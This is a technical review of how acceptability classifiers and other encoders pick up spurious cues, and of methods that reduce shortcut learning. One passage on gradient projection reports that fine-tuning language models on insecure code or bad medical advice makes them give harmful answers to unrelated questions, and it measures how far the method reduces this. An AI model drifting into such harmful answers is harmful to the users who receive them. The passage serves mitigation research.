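In language inference, the only selected pattern that neither BERT nor RoBERTa used was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" about tenfold. RoBERTa alone ignored three more patterns, which were also associated with "contradiction". In a dataset of toxic comments, both classifiers used all ten selected patterns.

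For sentiment, UNMASK could test only 5 patterns in one dataset and 8 in another, and it found that BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as the right result, since words of praise express the label and are not spurious. However, an edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps a review positive has to leave or add praise elsewhere. BERT might rely on "wonderful" and still give nearly the same answer after such an edit, so the result is weak evidence that it ignores such words.

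In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct answer. But even a successful edit may change other properties of the text. UNMASK also often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. UNMASK can't find cues that don't fit into a short program, such as style or topic.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test acceptability, where editing would be harder. To shorten "\*The guests was leaving the hotel by the river" without changing its label, a language model must leave the mistake uncorrected. People would also have to check the answer, since the models that Tang and Qu tested missed most of the labels that human judges rejected.

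### Information held and information used

As the Bangla verbs showed, a classifier can leave information unused. In the simplest case, its output layer gives that information no weight. Suppose a classifier's last vector has two numbers, $g$ for whether a question word has its gap and $l$ for whether the sentence is short. The output layer computes the score

$$z = 0 \cdot g + 2 \cdot l$$

A probe can decode $g$ perfectly even though changing $g$ would not alter the acceptability prediction. Real networks are less clear-cut, but any feature that a probe finds in them may likewise have no effect on the prediction.

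Finding a spurious cue in the vectors is equally inconclusive. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERTs trained to resist known shortcuts in language inference and fact checking. The training uses a deliberately weak model to learn the shortcut, then discourages BERT from making the same predictions. To measure how accessible the cue was, they divided the number of bits needed to send its labels without the network's vectors by the number needed with them. A higher ratio, called compression, means the cue is easier to extract.

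For complete word overlap in the inference dataset MNLI, compression was 1.9 in the pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the eight versions trained to resist shortcuts, it was between 3.6 and 4.9. Those versions also resisted the cue better, with 53% to 75% accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Resistance and accessibility were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and a few models resisted the shortcut better even though it was less accessible in them, so the pattern isn't a general law. One plausible explanation is that a network has to detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs with caution. By the same reasoning, a probe that finds sentence length in a CoLA classifier doesn't show that the classifier uses length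 as a shortcut. The classifier might use length to correct for the difficulty of long sentences, or might not use it at all.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found a similar gap for grammar. They trained probes to recover which words depend on which in 32 pretrained models, including encoders, and compared the results with accuracy on BLiMP. None of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. For difficult contrasts where one link seems essential, such as the link between a subject and its verb, they checked whether the probe found that link and whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results agreed in only 40% to 60% of cases.

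### What a convincing case needs

To show that a classifier has learned a grammatical rule, researchers need to state the rule, find an internal variable that tracks it across constructions, and show that changing the variable changes the verdict as the rule predicts. For the rule that a question word needs a gap, the variable should distinguish sentences with and without the gap in main questions, embedded questions and relative clauses. Researchers should use only some of these constructions to find the variable and test it on the others. Sentence length should also vary independently of the gap, as in the earlier test with 800 sentences, so that the variable can't just be tracking length.

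Switching the variable to "gap present" while the classifier processes "\*What did John fry the potato?" should then make it accept the sentence. Switching it to "gap absent" should make the classifier reject "What did John fry?" Neither change should affect its classification of "\*The guests was leaving", and random changes of the same size should not have these effects.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a further test, which is to correct the variable where the network represents it incorrectly. In an earlier experiment on verb agreement, researchers adjusted a language model's activations so a probe's reading moved closer to the correct grammatical number. The model's predictions improved, which is evidence that it used this information.

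Nobody appears to have shown all three for an acceptability classifier. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025 and found that only 19% used interventions and only 11 used the CoLA task. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on sentences with randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled words, and it also worked on CoLA and BLiMP. Even a probe limited to about ten of a model's internal values did fairly well on BLiMP. The signal the probe detects, like the grammaticality direction that Li and Kim found, is a candidate for the internal variable, but neither study changed its candidate to test the effect.

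The closest case is in Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, which examines the gap rule in language models. After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end, but after "The man knows that the teacher liked", it needs an object such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka copied the output of single attention heads from one sentence to the other and measured how far the prediction moved. This kind of intervention is known as activation patching. For gaps, their measure is the log odds-ratio from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for such interventions:

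$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{end})}{p(\text{her})}\cdot\frac{p^*(\text{her})}{p^*(\text{end})}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability before the change and $p^*$ is the probability after it. For example, if the sentence's end was six times as likely as "her" before the change and half as likely after it, the result is $\log 12 \approx 2.5$. A result of 0 means the change had no effect.

Kumon and Yanaka found that the same few attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B had strong effects across seven constructions with gaps. Amplifying the heads they identified also improved accuracy on acceptability benchmarks. They found no comparable shared mechanism for words like "any". An alternative method, which has to learn where to intervene, gave unstable results when the vocabulary changed. However, their models are decoders that predict the next word, and fine-tuning an encoder on CoLA might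 produce a classifier that uses such heads differently or not at all.

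## Whether better training, wider data and newer models close the gap

Some recent training methods make classifiers rely less on spurious cues, and newer encoders score higher on some acceptability datasets. Neither result shows that acceptability classifiers now do better on new sentence types. The papers behind the four training methods below did not test acceptability, and the comparisons of newer encoders mostly use test sentences with the same kinds of violation as the training data.

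An average score is a poor way to choose between remedies. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of familiar sentence types and 65% of new ones, and one test sentence in ten is of a new type. Its average is 83%. Raising the familiar score to 88% would lift the average to 85.7%, while raising the score on new types to 85% would close the gap but lift the average only to 85%.

### Giving counterexamples more influence

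Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, dilute the cue inside the encoder's vectors. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a much smaller encoder on the same data. The examples it gets wrong are probably counterexamples to the easy cues.
2. While training the main encoder, pair each remaining example with a random probable counterexample that has the same label.
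3. Mix the two vectors, classify the mixture and update the weights as usual.

The mixture is

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j)$$

where $f$ gives the front token's vector, $x_i$ is the ordinary example, $x_j$ is the counterexample and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the cue has the value 1 in $x_i$ and −1 in $x_j$, while the intended feature is 1 in both. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the cue falls to 0.5 and the intended feature stays at 1.

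The table shows accuracy for the smaller BERT, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Familiar data, ordinary training | Familiar data, interpolated | Shifted data, ordinary training | Shifted data, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (HANS) | 84.9% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 90.2% | 89.8% | 33.8% | 56.9% |
| Fact checking | 88.4% | 87.8% | 55.9% | 68.7% |

These gains are large and have almost no drawbacks, but they don't amount to learning the intended rule. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of HANS. A classifier that got all of that half right would need only 51% accuracy on the other half to reach 75.6% overall.

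Korakakis and colleagues also used GLUE-X, the collection of distant test sets, and the average over six tasks rose from 69.3% to 72.4%. CoLA is a GLUE-X task but was not among those six.

The method might do very little on CoLA, because a weak classifier tends to accept nearly everything, as Juzek's BERT did. The acceptable sentences would then all count as ordinary examples and the unacceptable ones as counterexamples. No acceptable sentence would have a partner with the same label, so the procedure would reduce to ordinary fine-tuning.

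Large learning rates, which make each weight update larger, also give counterexamples more influence on training, without any extra model. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates make a network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the easy cue. The network then makes confident errors on the counterexamples, and these errors dominate the loss.

A network that follows the cue might receive a batch of 90 ordinary examples and 10 counterexamples. The margin is the difference between its scores for the two labels.

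| Margin | Loss per ordinary example | Loss per counterexample | Counterexamples' share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 99% |

These experiments all used images or synthetic data. In one, networks learned to recognise digits whose colour matched the label in 97.5% of the training pictures. On pictures where colour was uninformative, one image network's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and larger rates generally gave higher accuracy. The learning rate had a smaller effect on a pretrained transformer, the closest case to a fine-tuned BERT. The transformer's accuracy on the hardest group of face photographs ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

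Two things could weaken the effect on CoLA. First, if 0.5% of the training sentences contradict a cue, only about one in seven batches of 32 sentences contains a counterexample. Second, larger updates change a pretrained encoder more, and in Yang and Park's artificial world, the networks whose weights changed most tended to generalise worst.

Wrong labels are a problem for both methods, because a mislabelled sentence looks just like a counterexample. Korakakis and colleagues tested this by corrupting 5% of the inference labels. Interpolated learning then scored 63.9% on HANS, compared with 38.1% for ordinary training. But ordinary training's score on familiar pairs also fell, from 84.9% to 41.8%. That drop is surprisingly steep, given that BERT still learns a good deal from CoLA even though the linguistics students rejected 13% of the CoLA labels they checked, so the noise result needs repeating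 before anyone relies on it.

### Removing part of the weight update

Another approach is to find the shortcut in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by $\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$. The singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

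Each piece responds to one direction $v_i$ in its input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, keep the strongest pieces and delete the rest, without further training. They tested three instruction-tuned language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on toxic comments, inference, paraphrase and fact checking. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the cue works and examples where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the pieces reduced this gap by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The abstract gives the reduction as up to fivefold, but 68% is only about threefold.

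The gain depended on which pieces they kept. Keeping random pieces worked less well, and keeping the weakest ones destroyed accuracy before the gap closed. However, they chose the best cut-off for each model and task using results on test data with balanced groups, which a user can't do without already knowing where the classifier fails.

Some of the improvement may also come from undoing the fine-tuning. In a control experiment, Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review in the training data. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and got 51% accuracy on reviews where the marker was uninformative. Deleting most of the fine-tuning update brought accuracy back to 87%, close to the original model's 88%. A BERT classifier for CoLA can't be restored this way, because its output layer doesn't exist before fine-tuning. Cherniavskii and colleagues had almost no success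 when they trained only that layer on a frozen BERT.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, make the opposite assumption, that the unwanted pattern is the strongest piece. They fine-tune once, record $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix, and discard the result. Then they fine-tune again from the pretrained weights and remove the part of every gradient $g$ that lies along the recorded pattern:

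$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,u_1v_1^\top\rangle\,u_1v_1^\top$$

The network keeps whatever it already knew in that direction, but the training data can no longer strengthen it.

The three tasks all involve generating text. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third task used financial advice from mostly right-leaning writers as training data.

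| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Harmful answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Harmful answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

The figure in the last row was 33.6% before any fine-tuning, so the method removed a little over half of the drift. The model kept most of what it had learned on the coding task, scoring 92.3% instead of 93.9%.

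The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because their unwanted patterns differ. Every insecure program in the training data came from the same malicious persona, whereas word overlap is present in only some inference pairs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that their method finds the pattern only if it is strong compared with the task. The match between the recorded directions and the true ones, where 1 is perfect, is at least

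$$1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}$$

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$ is the strength of the task's average gradient, $\bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the unwanted pattern, and $r_T$ is roughly the number of separate skills the task involves. With a task strength of 1, a pattern strength of 5 and 16 skills, the match is at least 0.9. If the pattern's strength is only 0.5, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

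The cues that researchers have measured in CoLA are weak, so the strongest piece of a CoLA update probably reflects the task more than any cue, and projecting it out could remove useful learning. Deleting the tail seems the better option for CoLA, but it could also remove what the classifier has learned about rare constructions, which may be weak too and sit in the tail with the shortcuts.

### Counterfactual pairs and wider coverage

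A counterfactual pair is a contrast set used for training. Someone edits a sentence just enough to reverse its label, and both versions go into the training data. Any property the edit doesn't change is then useless as a cue. For the rare construction with 30 training sentences, a spurious cue matches 29 of the labels. If every sentence gets a partner with the same cue and the opposite label, the cue matches only one of the partners' labels, so it is right for 30 of the 60 sentences, no better than chance. Unlike inoculation, which adds a few counterexamples to a known cue, pairs work even for cues that nobody has thought of.

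Counterfactual pairs don't prevent a model from relying on features that the edit itself changes. If editors usually create violations by adding words, longer sentences will more often be unacceptable, and a model can use length as a cue. It could then correctly label both sentences in the pair "What did John fry?" and "\*What did John fry the potato?" by length alone. Editors therefore need to create the same violation in several ways, and to repair unacceptable sentences as well as spoil acceptable ones.

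CoLA already contains many pairs of similar sentences, because linguists like to contrast them. *QFrCoLA*, the Quebec French dataset, has them too, since its sources print correct and incorrect forms side by side. Nearly every example of an anglicism, a word or construction borrowed from English, comes with its approved alternative. Yet the fine-tuned encoders did worse on anglicisms than on any other kind of violation. Anglicisms are also the smallest category and occur often in ordinary French text, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, but it does show that pairs alone don't guarantee good performance.

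Adding labelled sentences with ellipsis to the training data would probably improve BERT's poor results on the sluicing and gapping articles, but ellipsis would then no longer be a new construction. To find out whether wider coverage helps with new types, researchers would have to add sentences with, say, ellipsis and comparatives, then test on a third construction that is still missing from the training data. They would also need a control trained with the same number of extra sentences of the old types.

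### Results in other languages

*QFrCoLA* also reports results for eight languages, using a separate BERT for each and averaging over ten seeds. The results for four of these languages show that most of the datasets reveal little about new sentence types.

| Language | Training sentences | Development MCC | Test MCC | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,551 | 0.639 | 0.544 | New publications |
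| French | 15,846 | 0.619 | 0.578 | Same source |
| Chinese | 4,134 | 0.444 | 0.482 | Random part of the same data |
| Norwegian | 116,195 | 0.560 | 0.560 | Same data |

The English drop of 0.095 is larger than in the earlier experiments with BERT. But French BERT lost 0.041 with no change of source, perhaps partly because the researchers used the development sentences to choose training settings, so a drop of that size in English could have the same cause.

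The Chinese figures don't measure performance on new sources. The dataset's test labels are not public, so *QFrCoLA* pooled the labelled sentences and split them at random. The French dataset has 2,675 sentences from a different source, the Académie française, which would test this better than the in-domain set in the table.

The French labels also record what a government language office approves, including rules against English influence, whereas CoLA deliberately leaves out prescriptive rules. For example, "rencontrer les besoins", modelled on "meet the needs", counts as unacceptable even if a speaker finds it natural. An encoder that accepts it might predict speakers' judgments well and still lose points.

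Larger training sets did not bring higher scores across languages. The Norwegian dataset is more than 13 times as large as the English one, but the BERT fine-tuned on it scored only a little higher on data like its training data than the English BERT did on data from new sources. The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

The researchers tested wider data more directly by training the multilingual XLM-R on all eight languages together, about 175,000 sentences. Its English MCC was 0.575 on familiar sources and 0.452 on new ones. Cherniavskii and colleagues trained the same encoder on English alone and got 0.517 and 0.489. The jointly trained model therefore scored higher on familiar sources but lower on new ones. The two teams used different settings, and two thirds of the combined data was Norwegian, so this is only a hint that training on more languages doesn't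 help with new sources.

Japanese is the exception. Japanese BERT scored close to 0 even on familiar sources, while XLM-R's score rose from 0.262 on those sources to 0.328 on a specialist journal with more complex constructions. Dataset difficulty and unstable training can evidently outweigh the effect of a new source.

### Newer encoders

In *LTZGLUE*, Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) tested several encoders on acceptability in Luxembourgish. They took correct sentences from an online dictionary and used a program to damage them by changing the verb's agreement, changing an adjective's ending, deleting two or three random words, or misspelling one word. The training data has 4,666 correct sentences and 10,012 damaged ones.

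The table gives F-scores, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned encoders.

| Fine-tuned encoder | F-score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| mmBERT, a newer multilingual encoder | 90.0 | 0.1 |
| LTZ-E1-mini | 89.3 | 2.9 |
| LuxemBERT | 89.2 | 0.2 |
| LTZ-E1-base | 83.2 | 8.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | 81.3 | 0.6 |
| XLM-R (base) | 70.3 | 4.6 |

mmBERT's lead over multilingual BERT is large and stable. A newer design is no guarantee of a high score, however. Plum and colleagues built the two LTZ-E1 encoders with a training recipe based on ModernBERT, and the larger one did worse than the smaller one and varied widely between runs. LuxemBERT, an older encoder trained on Luxembourgish, nearly matched the best.

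All four kinds of damage occur in both the training and the test sentences, so these scores only measure how well the encoder detects kinds of violation it was trained on. Deleting words can also leave a good sentence. "The old man slept very well" is still fine without "old" and "very", but the shortened version would be labeled unacceptable. An encoder may therefore learn some patterns in how the program damages sentences along with Luxembourgish grammar.

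Researchers could run a harder test on the same data by removing one kind of damage from the training sentences, fine-tuning again and testing on that kind alone. If mmBERT still outperformed multilingual BERT, that would be evidence that newer encoders generalise better to new violations.

### Prompted language models

A prompted language model receives a description of the task instead of thousands of labelled examples, so it cannot pick up spurious cues from CoLA's training labels. It usually does worse than a fine-tuned encoder in the published comparisons, but those comparisons don't test the two on equal terms.

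Plum and colleagues prompted four models to label the Luxembourgish sentences. GPT-5-mini scored 75.2, Qwen3-235B 67.8, Gemma-3-27B 58.7 and Llama 3.3 41.4. The best encoder scored 90.0, but it had been trained on more than 14,000 labelled sentences with exactly these kinds of damage. It could therefore learn what the benchmark counts as an error, such as a rare spelling in a language whose spelling is still being standardised, while the prompted models had to guess. The researchers also ran each prompted model only once and discarded malformed answers before scoring.

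The ranking can reverse on other tasks. On Luxembourgish inference, GPT-5-mini scored 88.5 and the best encoder scored 52.8. Part of that lead is suspect because the researchers used GPT-5-mini to check the labels of the inference data.

*QFrCoLA* reports far worse results for prompted models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. Their MCCs were between −0.04 and 0.07 on English sentences from new publications, and also close to 0 in French. The paper concludes that the models had not acquired the ability to judge acceptability. This conclusion is too strong, because the near-zero scores probably reflect the testing tool more than the models. The researchers used a ready-made zero-shot classification tool designed for models already fine-tuned on language inference, and a general language model has no trained output layer for it. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked most Dutch sentence pairs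 correctly in tests by Wang, Qiu and colleagues.

The more recent models that Tang and Qu tested nearly always agreed with the majority of human judges. But the test used only sentence pairs, so the results are not comparable with an MCC on CoLA.

### Test sentences in the pretraining text

A newer model may score higher because it judges acceptability better, or because its training data included the evaluation sentences. CoLA's training and development sentences have been on the web with their labels since 2018, so any later web crawl could include them. Withholding the test labels gives only partial protection, because the sentences come from published books and articles that print an asterisk next to unacceptable examples.

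The pretraining text for the LTZ-E1 encoders includes example sentences from the dictionary that supplied the Luxembourgish benchmark's acceptability data. Their pretraining therefore probably included the correct versions of many test sentences, but not the damaged ones. An encoder could then correctly label a familiar sentence just by recognising it, without any knowledge of grammar. This overlap gave the LTZ-E1 encoders no visible advantage over mmBERT, but mmBERT's pretraining text may contain the dictionary too. Plum and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap may inflate the scores of the large language models.

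Researchers can estimate the effect by writing new sentences of the same types with different words. These invented accuracies show how:

| | Published sentences | New sentences of the same types |
|---|---|---|
| Older encoder | 65% | 64% |
| Newer model | 90% | 70% |

The newer model is 25 points ahead on the published sentences but 6 points ahead on the new ones, which it can't have read. If human judges find both sets equally easy, the 6-point lead is the better estimate of real progress, and most of the other 19 points probably come from familiarity with the published text.

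Doing well on this check doesn't show that a large model can generalize to a construction it has never met, because its pretraining text probably covers nearly every construction that linguists have described. A model trained on a textbook's discussion of gapping, for example, may judge new gapping sentences well because the book explained the rule. That ability is still useful to anyone who wants correct judgements.

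### Comparisons that would measure the gap

The results above leave several direct comparisons to make:

- **Training methods on acceptability.** Fine-tune the same encoder on CoLA with and without each method, leaving out one construction at a time, and report accuracy on that construction over at least ten seeds. Training the output layer first belongs in the same comparison.
- **Pairs against plain data.** Add 1,000 counterfactual sentences to one copy of the training data and 1,000 ordinary sentences to another, then test both classifiers on constructions found in neither.
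- **Older and newer encoders.** Fine-tune BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT with equal effort spent on choosing settings, and test them on newly written sentences with sluicing and gapping, where the older BERT was weakest.
- **Encoders and prompted models.** Give a current language model the labelling instructions and a few dozen labelled examples, and have it judge the same new sentences one at a time. Human judges should rate them too, so that a low score on a disputed sentence doesn't count as a failure.
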